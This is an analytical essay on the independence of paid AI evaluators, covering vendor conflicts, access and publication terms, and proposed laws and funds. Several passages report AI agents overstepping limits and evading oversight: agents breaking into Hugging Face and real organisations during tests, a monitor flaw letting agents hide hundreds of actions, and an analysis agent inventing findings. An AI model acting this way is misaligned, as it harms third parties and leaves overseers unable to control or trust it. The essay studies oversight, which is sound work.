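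Reviewers paid a fixed amount per item face the same pressure to work quickly as other workers on piece rates. At 50 cents per conversation, a reviewer who spends one minute on each earns $30 an hour, while a colleague who spends three minutes earns $10. The employer can catch careless reviewers by mixing in conversations that experts have already labelled. This works less well for a new kind of harm, because no expert has yet labelled an example.

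Companies also sell software that monitors a model. Gray Swan advertises Cygnal, its product for blocking attacks and unsafe outputs, as having the highest block rate, the fewest false alarms and the shortest delay on the market. A customer will notice false alarms and delays almost immediately, but may never discover a harmful output the software missed. The vendor therefore has more reason to keep false alarms down than to catch every rare harmful output, unless the customer regularly tests the product with known attacks.

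### Selling other services to the same client

Gray Swan's other main product, Shade, attacks a customer's AI system to find its weaknesses. Each weakness Shade finds gives the customer a reason to buy protection, which Gray Swan also sells. A vendor in this position may be tempted to exaggerate problems rather than hide them.

Apollo Research has a more complicated conflict of interest because it is developing Watcher, a monitoring tool for agents that write software, while also testing developers' own monitors. According to *AI Agent Monitoring*, Apollo ran a pilot test of one of OpenAI's monitors in September 2026, after a similar pilot with Anthropic, and is helping OpenAI fix the weaknesses it found. A poor result for a developer's monitor could make Watcher look better, but the developer is also a potential Watcher customer, which gives Apollo a reason not to offend it. Apollo's rules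 on conflicts of interest, published before it announced the product business, do not mention product sales.

There is a reasonable case for combining the two kinds of work. *The case for AGI safety products* argues that some tools can both make money and make the most advanced AI systems safer, because improving the tools for customers also improves safety. People who build a monitor also learn how monitors fail, which should make them better at testing someone else's.

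Companies that sell training data also have a reason to favour their clients when they rank AI models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* takes Scale AI as its main example. Scale sold data to developers, including OpenAI and Cohere, and ranked their models on its own leaderboard. It kept the test questions secret so that developers could not train their models on them, but secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the questions favour Scale's clients.

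The same article describes an experiment on whether this arrangement could produce bias even if everyone acted honestly. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stood in for the expert staff of two competing data companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two new models on 805 other questions. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers 51% of the time, while Claude preferred that same model 39% of the time.

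The difference of about 12 percentage points was enough to change the ranking. GPT-4o rated the two new models almost level, while Claude rated the one trained on Claude's answers clearly higher. The experiment shows that a judge can favour a familiar style without intending to cheat. It compared only one pair of judges, and it is weaker evidence about human experts, whose tastes vary more than those of a single AI model.

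A developer can also pay for the benchmark itself. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 difficult mathematics questions. OpenAI owns them and can see the questions and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch kept back. Such access could help a developer prepare its models for the test, but it does not show that OpenAI did so.

The 50 hidden questions provide a check, because a model that had trained on the others should do worse on these. But the set is so small that, although it could expose a large unfair advantage, it might miss a modest one. A model that could solve half of all such questions would often score anywhere between about 36% and 64% on a set of 50 by luck alone.

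### When a developer buys its supplier

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose tools help companies test AI applications for security flaws and other harmful behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). More than a quarter of the 500 largest American companies used these tools. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents. Once the sale is complete, Promptfoo customers testing applications built on OpenAI's models will be using tools that OpenAI owns.

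OpenAI said it would keep developing the free, open-source version of Promptfoo. Outsiders can read that code and see whether the tests favour OpenAI's models, but they may not be able to check the features inside Frontier this way. Most of Promptfoo's users were businesses testing their own applications, so the sale weakens outside checks on OpenAI's new models less than buying a firm like Irregular would.

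A few months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had agreed to buy Neptune, a company it already worked closely with. Neptune's software lets researchers watch how a model changes during training. This is closer to supplying a measuring tool than to inspecting models, but the purchase is another example of a supplier becoming part of its client.

The possibility of a sale can affect a vendor long before anyone makes an offer. If its founders and investors hope that a large developer will buy the company, *R* includes the price of the whole business as well as the profit on future tests. A vendor that has raised tens of millions of dollars from investors may have to sell eventually, and the companies it tests are plausible buyers.

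## What may an outside AI evaluator see, publish and stop?

A developer has a good deal of control even over an evaluator it does not pay. METR takes no fees from developers and is not hoping to be bought by one, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and the developer holds the records of what the model has done.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI set the range of dates they could examine and at first offered them two days on its premises. The investigation covered seven questions, which left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free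 access to OpenAI's models.

They also knew that a painful experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Their worry was partly public-spirited, since everyone would know less if developers stopped inviting investigators, but it still gave OpenAI some influence over the report.

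Some evaluators have less to lose if developers cut them off. A member of Redwood Research who writes online as Buck commented that this would be a nuisance but would not threaten the organisation, which does not depend much on official relationships with developers.

### What evaluators may see

An evaluator with query access can send prompts to a model and read its answers, much as a customer can. This is enough to learn whether the model will explain how to make a weapon, but it's a poor way to look for behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. If a model gives dishonest advice on one topic in 10,000, a tester who tries 500 different topics at random has a 5% chance of finding it.

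More access makes it easier for an evaluator to find problems. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an evaluator who can read it may see why a model did something as well as what it did. Internal documents help an evaluator judge whether the developer's own tests support its claims. For its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) received an internal critique of the report by another Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy.

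The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading developers, acknowledges in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that documents describe how the developer designed a system to work, which may differ from how it works under stress. A reviewer who cannot also test the system may miss a new way of breaking it.

The deepest access includes the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves) and its training data. In a 2025 experiment, researchers planted a hidden objective in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. According to Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, auditors succeeded only when they had the weights and training data, and the team limited to querying the model failed.

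One team's failure could be partly due to a lack of skill or bad luck. The successful auditors also had access to both the weights and the training data, so this comparison cannot separate the value of the two. But the result makes sense, because someone who can search the training data may find the documents from which the model learned its objective, while someone who can only query the model has to guess what to ask. Dillingham and colleagues add that most outside auditors can only query the model.

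A few evaluators now get much more access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic is more cautious with its newer partners, such as SecureBio, which is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

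In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors "employee-like access". In November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two research labs, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's list of what they may receive includes unreleased versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. That is far more than being able to query a model, but each assessor gets only what OpenAI has agreed to provide for its task. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run, which OpenAI acknowledged was narrower than METR had proposed.

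Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI can also approve the members of the assessment team and choose which employees the team interviews. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but these details come largely from the published announcements. A company that chooses the interviewees can steer assessors away from an engineer who thinks a safeguard does not work.

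Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration, and that the dismissals could deter others whether or not they were justified. All three researchers criticised the November terms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors haggling over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public.

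### How much time they get

Evaluators also need time to use their access. In April 2025 the Financial Times found that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with its new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first and relied on automated tools and tests of nearly finished models. Automation can speed up standard tests, but it helps less when an evaluator has to work out what caused a strange result.

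At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI invited them back twice, so they spent six days on the premises in total. To read every message in that time, each of the three would have had to read one about every seven seconds for eight hours a day, leaving no time for the transcripts.

The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

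During the return visits, OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts, and the investigators discovered that a term they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent. If the investigation had ended after two days, they would have published that mistake.

Other assessments in 2026 lasted longer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The table compares this exercise with the Hugging Face investigation and two of the assessments OpenAI announced in November.

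| Assessment at OpenAI | Time | What the assessors can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in (METR and Redwood) | Six days on site | Messages between agents and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning | OpenAI could redact anything not already public, except the broad scope and terms |
| Monitoring system (METR and Redwood) | Three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary only; the assessors could not disclose redactions |
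| Hidden disobedience by models (Apollo Research) | Four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information |
| Quality of alignment tests (Transluce) | Six weeks | Selected models, the tests and their results | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

### What evaluators may publish

An evaluator can usually publish what it finds by testing a model that is already on sale. Stricter rules apply to what it learns before release. OpenAI told a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that results from that period were confidential or needed its approval. OpenAI also had "the final say" on what went into its system cards, including the excerpts from outside testers' reports.

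That makes selective quotation possible. A tester might write, "We saw no sabotage in 200 trials, but the model often seemed to know that we were testing it." A system card could accurately quote the first half and omit the caveat that makes it much less reassuring. Readers could discover the omission only if the tester was free to publish the whole sentence.

A separate review under the evaluator's own name is a better safeguard. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it said that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. But METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of assumptions that its own assessment depended on, so readers had to trust that METR had understood those answers and judged them sensibly.

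An assessor examines a company's private evidence and publishes a conclusion without the facts behind it. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", though not as an insult. It lets the company keep its secrets while the public still learns something, but other experts cannot check the reasoning because they have not seen the evidence.

In the Hugging Face case, the investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public report to 30 for intellectual property reasons, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on the draft, which led to corrections and to changes in structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators were allowed to state at the top that no redaction was important to their conclusions unless they had noted it. This protected readers better than the terms of the monitoring exercise, in which OpenAI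 received a 61-page report and the public got a summary that didn't indicate what was missing.

Developers and evaluators were still arguing about these terms that autumn. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

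Later terms were better. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI does not allow redactions "simply because a finding is unfavorable", and Apollo may explain how any redaction affects its conclusions.

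Apollo accepted a tighter rule about publishing what OpenAI employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing office rumours, but an employee's warning may never reach the public if the company keeps no record of the problem.

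### Why developers limit access

Developers have legitimate reasons for some of these limits. A thief who obtained the model weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and detailed findings about how a safeguard fails may help someone get around it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights. It expects assessors to sign confidentiality agreements and show that they can keep information secure before they receive any.

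Evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March. The key gave access only to publicly available models, and METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in this incident or in another that year. Still, a developer could reasonably worry about what attackers might find at an organisation that also works with several of the developer's rivals.

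Trade secrets are the hardest to deal with because an evaluator often needs the same information a rival would want. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were copies of an unreleased research model. Details of how OpenAI trained that model could help explain why its agents behaved as they did, but might also be very valuable to a competitor. OpenAI redacted some of this information from the report.

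METR's team at Anthropic works separately, so that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR has proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately and publish promptly, and that evaluators tell readers about limits on their access. The Decoder reported that METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of AI agents' misbehaviour, a broader inquiry than OpenAI allowed at first.

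A separate team and company-owned laptops reduce the risk that a secret will reach a competitor, and so weaken the case for withholding information from the evaluator. But they don't help a company that mainly worries about a damaging report. The Frontier Model Forum's "minimum information necessary" is also hard to apply to open-ended research, because neither side can know in advance which document will matter.

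### Can an evaluator delay a release?

The published terms of OpenAI and Anthropic give evaluators various rights to look and to publish, but no right to delay a release. Confidential contracts could contain one, though a developer that had made such a strong commitment would probably want people to know. The Frontier Model Forum treats outside assessments as a way to inform a developer's decisions.

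Government testers are in much the same position when they depend on voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American institute, CAISI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. By combining them with another technique, CAISI could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI presented the work as an example of outside testing that led to better security, and it was useful. But although CAISI had early access to the product, it was attacking the version OpenAI had already released, so any customers at risk were already using it.

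Serious findings normally go to the developer, which decides what to do about them. In the monitoring exercise, METR and Redwood found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. At Hanford, by contrast, the safety official could stop the plant and decided when it could restart, so the contractor would have had to convince him that it had fixed the problem.

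Evaluators can sometimes get a developer to change what it tells the public. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covered the danger of AI systems automating AI research. In May, METR (2026) expected the public version of the report to change in ways its updated review had anticipated, and it published both versions of its review so readers could compare them. This influence came about three months after the report's date. An earlier review, of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, took a month to appear (METR, 2026). Reviews this slow can correct the public record, but they come too late to delay a launch.

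An evaluator can also refuse to give an assessment. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments, records that Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Claude Opus 4.6. A refusal may be more informative than a weak endorsement, but Apollo's did not prevent the model's release. A refusal works only if readers notice the missing assessment and the developer cannot find a more accommodating tester.

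The power to stop work would not solve every problem. The Hanford safety office had that power and still cancelled an inspection that it expected the contractor to fail. But its officials could have halted the work if they had been willing to. An AI evaluator that finds a serious danger a week before a launch has to persuade the developer to act, and if its contract forbids publication, it cannot warn anyone else.

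### Who answers for a faulty test?

Evaluations can themselves cause harm, and it may then be unclear whether the developer or the vendor is responsible. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests in an environment belonging to the vendor Irregular. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and said that the same partner had built all four evaluations.

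In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Both companies contributed to what went wrong. Irregular had chosen a fictional company with the same name as a real website. Anthropic incorrectly told Claude that it had no internet access, and its instructions set no limits on where Claude could search. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, and acknowledged that both could have checked the connections beforehand and watched the tests more carefully.

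The first incident happened in January 2026, but neither company noticed the open connection until July, when Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Each company could easily have assumed that the other was handling the connection. At Hanford, the safety office had the specific job of checking that the two sides' arrangements matched.

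The explanation of an incident also affects who gets the blame. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with its models, treating the faulty environment as the main cause. At the end of August, it also blamed the models' recklessness and their tendency to reason towards a convenient conclusion. In September, after further experiments, it concluded that the models had disregarded good evidence that they were on the real internet. This put more of the responsibility on Anthropic's product. The company deserves credit for correcting itself, but for about a month the public had only its first, more favourable account.

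METR is now investigating all four incidents under an initial eight-week agreement. It can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The inquiry is much wider than the first two days at OpenAI, and should let METR check both Anthropic's explanation and the vendor's part in the failure.

Anthropic wrote in July that it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a sensible way to make sure somebody fixes the problem, but it does not settle who is legally liable. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, warned in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* that victims of such attacks could file criminal complaints. A victim seeking compensation might have to show which company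 left the connection open, using records that only the two companies hold.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after the incidents and has since resumed them with new rules for organisations that test these models with reduced safeguards. These organisations should normally cut off internet access and verify this before every evaluation, check that each task is solvable, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor it in real time. These precautions are reasonable, but they also give Anthropic more say over how outsiders test its models. For example, an evaluator that wants to see how an unreleased model behaves on the live internet now has to work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its limits.

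## Which arrangements make a paid evaluator more independent?

Developers and evaluators have so far settled most of the terms of outside testing between themselves. Governments are starting to add requirements, but most of these still let the developer choose and pay its evaluator.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers of control. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

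The companies choose and pay the auditor. CNA (2026) reported that they had agreed to hire one by 31 December and would aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027. No signatory appeared to have named an auditor for this purpose by early December. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements with METR and other evaluators, but the accord does not settle whether those would count.

The AI accord has no legal force, no penalties, no supervising agency and no technical standards for what an auditor must test, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it also lacks a common auditor appointed by the government. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) has no rule on what the auditor may see or publish.

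A board committee is a better recipient of bad news than the managers who want to launch the model, because those managers could ignore a report that nobody else had read. But directors also serve the company, so even if the committee insisted on repairs, the public might never learn that the model had needed them.

Voluntary promises may also not last. In 2023 several of these companies made commitments to the Biden administration that included outside security testing. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, only some of the 16 companies it contacted before the next administration took office explicitly said they would keep their commitments, though the others had not necessarily dropped theirs. The new accord may change little if its signatories already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, as the critical commentary *Incumbent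 Advantage* argues.

### Europe's code of practice

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can use a code of practice (European Commission, 2025) to comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the code must normally have qualified independent evaluators test its model, in addition to its own staff. These evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and must reach their conclusions free from its control.

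This definition rules out dependence but does not mention fees. An evaluator that earned 2% of its income from a developer would probably qualify as independent, and one that earned 60% probably would not, but the code sets no threshold. Free use of a developer's models might also count as operational dependence, which could call even METR's independence into question.

The code is stronger on access. Where appropriate, evaluators should be able to examine the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also have enough time, at least 20 working days for most tests, whereas the METR and Redwood investigators had six at OpenAI. The developer needs the evaluators' permission to store or analyse their questions and the model's answers, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the test.

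A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. The second is when it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and could not appoint a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Exempting developers who search for an evaluator and find none is practical, because a small market may have nobody available. But the developer sets the fee, and a call that offers $50,000 for a test costing $300,000 is likely to fail. The AI Office would have to notice that the search failed because of the low fee rather than a shortage of experts. Even when an evaluation takes place, the developer makes the final judgement about the risk, so an evaluator cannot delay a release.

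### The audit law in Illinois

Three American states have laws on the most advanced models, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York require no independent audit. New York's legislature had passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

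Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted in July 2026, requires a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above a set level of computing power to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the result. The first audits are due from 2028.

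The developer can still hire someone else the following year, as OpenAI can under its similar rule on payment. The Illinois General Assembly also did not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could sell the same developer a monitoring product.

The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, without redactions. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises and forbid note-taking or copying. These restrictions are workable for a short policy document but would seriously hamper an auditor comparing thousands of test results.

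The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe what kind of material it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version, so the law does not guarantee that anyone outside the company and its auditor will read the unredacted report.

The audit is also narrow, because it tests only whether the company has complied with the law and followed its own safety framework. The law lists ten topics the framework must cover, but the company sets its own thresholds for danger. A company could therefore set weak thresholds, follow them perfectly, and receive a clean report.

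### A common fund that assigns evaluators

None of these rules stops a developer from replacing an evaluator whose findings it dislikes. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors tried a more direct remedy, in which someone other than the audited company chose the auditor and the payment came from a central pool. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which the leading companies would pay into a fund that selects and pays the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from the industry and civil society.

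Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spent $20 billion would pay

0.0005 × $20 billion = $10 million

Koivula and Tlaie estimate contributions of about $10 million to $50 million, which they compare to the average audit fee of a large listed American company. Because the amount depends on spending, a company could not reduce it to punish a critical report.

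However, the fund could make assessors dependent on it instead of on a particular developer, because it might be their only large customer. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers themselves, provide the initial money. If those members had too much influence over the fund, an assessor known for harsh reports might receive fewer assignments, even if no company asked for this.

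Random assignment among qualified assessors would make this harder. A compulsory levy would also be safer than voluntary contributions, because a company could not leave the fund after a bad result. Nobody has tested whether developers would accept a levy.

A fund could also pay for the model use that evaluators now get free from developers. But it could not make a developer open its records or hand over an unreleased model, and it would not give evaluators any right to publish their findings or stop a release.

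### Licensed verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators. The government would license these regulators and hold them to safety standards. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, supporters believe that legislators understand the technology too poorly to write good detailed rules, and that such rules would soon be out of date. They expect private verifiers to know the technology better and compete to develop good methods.

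Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets the state approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. California's SB 813, which failed, would have gone further by shielding certified developers from some lawsuits. That would have made a certificate more valuable, giving developers more reason to look for a lenient verifier.

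The most detailed version is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as awaiting action in committee. The bill has an audit requirement much like the one in Illinois, and adds a stricter system for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It would work as follows:

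1. The Commerce Department licenses verifiers after checking their methods and their independence from the industry.
2. The developer chooses a licensed verifier and hires it for continuing assessments.
3. The verifier examines unredacted documents, computer systems and staff, and must report any significant limits on its access.
4. At least every six months, it sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time.
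5. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
6. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

This improves on the Illinois law in several ways. The verifier has to judge whether the safety measures are adequate, not only whether the company followed its own framework. The developer and the government receive the report at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate a softer version before the government reads it. If an official thinks the developer has redacted too much, the department can read the full report and decide whether it has.

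Still, the developer picks and pays the verifier. The Institute for Law & AI considers this the main flaw in such proposals, since a verifier can lose business by setting high standards. New York licensed its vehicle testers too, but garages with more nearby competitors passed more cars.

Supporters could reply that verifiers would have much more to lose than a garage. The department must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier has approved turn out not to control catastrophic risk adequately, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The department could also order an extra assessment to check an earlier finding.

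The earlier formula for a false pass helps to show how much this threat would matter. Suppose that a client is worth $10 million in future profit to a verifier, and an honest report raises the chance of losing that client by 40 percentage points. Honesty then costs $4 million on average. If losing its licence would cost the verifier $20 million, then to deter a verifier that cares only about money, the government must catch a false pass with a probability of at least

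$4 million ÷ $20 million = 20%

The government might manage that for a test it can repeat, such as whether a safeguard blocks known attacks. It would be much harder for a judgement that a disaster is unlikely, because the government might never find out that the judgement was wrong.

The exception for problems the verifier had already identified could also encourage defensive reports. A verifier that listed 300 possible weaknesses would be more likely to keep its licence than one that emphasised the three worst, but its report would be less useful.

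The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small verifier might refuse the work, since one lawsuit could bankrupt it. But the immunity would remove one of the penalties for carelessness and leave the threat of losing a verifier's licence as the main deterrent. Capping liability would be a compromise, because verifiers could buy insurance but would still lose something if they were negligent.

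The strictest rules would apply only to very large companies, which could easily afford an assessment. Giving a verifier this much access would be a bigger sacrifice for them than paying its fee. Some in the industry think the system would be too demanding, and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft.

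### Making insurers bear some of the loss

The Institute for Law & AI prefers compulsory liability insurance. Developers would have to buy cover for harm their models might cause, and insurers would assess the risk before setting a price. An insurer that was too lenient would lose its own money when claims arrived, whereas a verifier that was too lenient would lose only its reputation and perhaps its licence.

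Insurance and inspection have long been linked. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. The association grew into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars and medical devices. Boilers suited this arrangement because each explosion did limited damage and came from faults that technicians could recognise.

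The worst AI accidents could be too large for any insurer to cover and too rare for it to price. Suppose that a policy pays up to $1 billion, and that a safeguard costing $10 million a year would reduce the yearly chance of a $50 billion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. On average, the safeguard would save society

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year

but it would save the insurer only

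0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million a year

The insurer would offer a discount of at most $1 million, so a developer that cared only about its premium would not buy the safeguard. The Illinois law and the federal bill both define a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A policy with a $1 billion limit would therefore run out at about the level of damage that counts as catastrophic.

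Many serious accidents would be much smaller than a catastrophe. In 2026, AI models broke into the systems of several real companies during tests, and insurers could learn which precautions work from a few years of claims from incidents like these. Some of those precautions, such as limiting a model's internet access, might also make a catastrophe less likely. Insurance could be a good way to deal with common failures even if it isn't enough for the worst ones.

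An insurer has little reason to inspect if victims cannot prove in court who caused the harm, because it then pays nothing. Koivula and Tlaie therefore argue for clear liability laws alongside insurance.

The developer would still choose its insurer, but the insurer would choose the inspector and could demand access before agreeing to cover a model. If the law prohibited uninsured models, a refusal to cover one could delay its release. But insurers would have no reason to publish their findings and might prefer to keep them from competing insurers.

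### Accreditation, rotation and bans on other services

Smaller reforms could improve the present market. Under accreditation, a recognised body confirms that an evaluator is competent and follows set standards. Rotation limits how long an evaluator can work for the same developer. A ban on other services would stop an evaluator from selling, for example, security software to a company it tests.

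Accreditation mainly addresses competence. It prevents a developer from hiring an obviously unqualified evaluator, but the developer can still pick the most lenient of the qualified ones. Accreditation could also keep out new evaluators if its standards require a long track record. The EU's code partly avoids this by accepting a PhD, a widely used test or three years of relevant work as evidence of expertise.

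Rotation reduces the future income that an evaluator risks by reporting honestly. If an evaluator may work for a developer for only three years, it has no renewal to lose in the last year. But other developers are potential clients, and they may notice who writes harsh reports. Auditors in Gujarat reported false readings even though certification and a three-year limit were already in place, so these measures are not enough by themselves.

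Rotation also wastes knowledge, because each new team would have to learn the developer's systems and jargon. One compromise would be to replace the person in charge but keep some of the staff, although this would leave the firm's income at risk.

The best-known argument for banning evaluators from selling other services is based on the American energy company Enron. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from consulting for Enron, and Koivula and Tlaie write that it overlooked signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Several AI evaluators also sell protection or monitoring tools. A complete ban could bankrupt some of them, or cut them off from practical experience that improves their tests. Forbidding an evaluator from selling other services to the developers it tests would be enough, but there are so few large developers that even this could take away most of its customers.

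The personal interests of an evaluator's staff also matter. Evaluators often hire people from AI companies, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that these people may own shares they cannot yet sell. Others may hope to work for a developer later. An evaluator can keep shareholders off a particular test, as Apollo Research does, but it has less control over where its staff hope to work next.

### Government evaluators

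A public evaluator does not need a developer's fees and reports to officials who are not trying to sell the model. Its access to models depends on the law. In June 2026 Trump signed an order establishing a system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) describes the system as voluntary.

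The history of the order shows how a company can influence an inspector it doesn't pay. PPC Land (2026) reported that a draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model, but that the final order allowed 30 after the industry objected. Thirty days is about as long as the 20 working days in the EU's code, so it may be enough for a standard test, but it leaves little time to investigate a surprising result.

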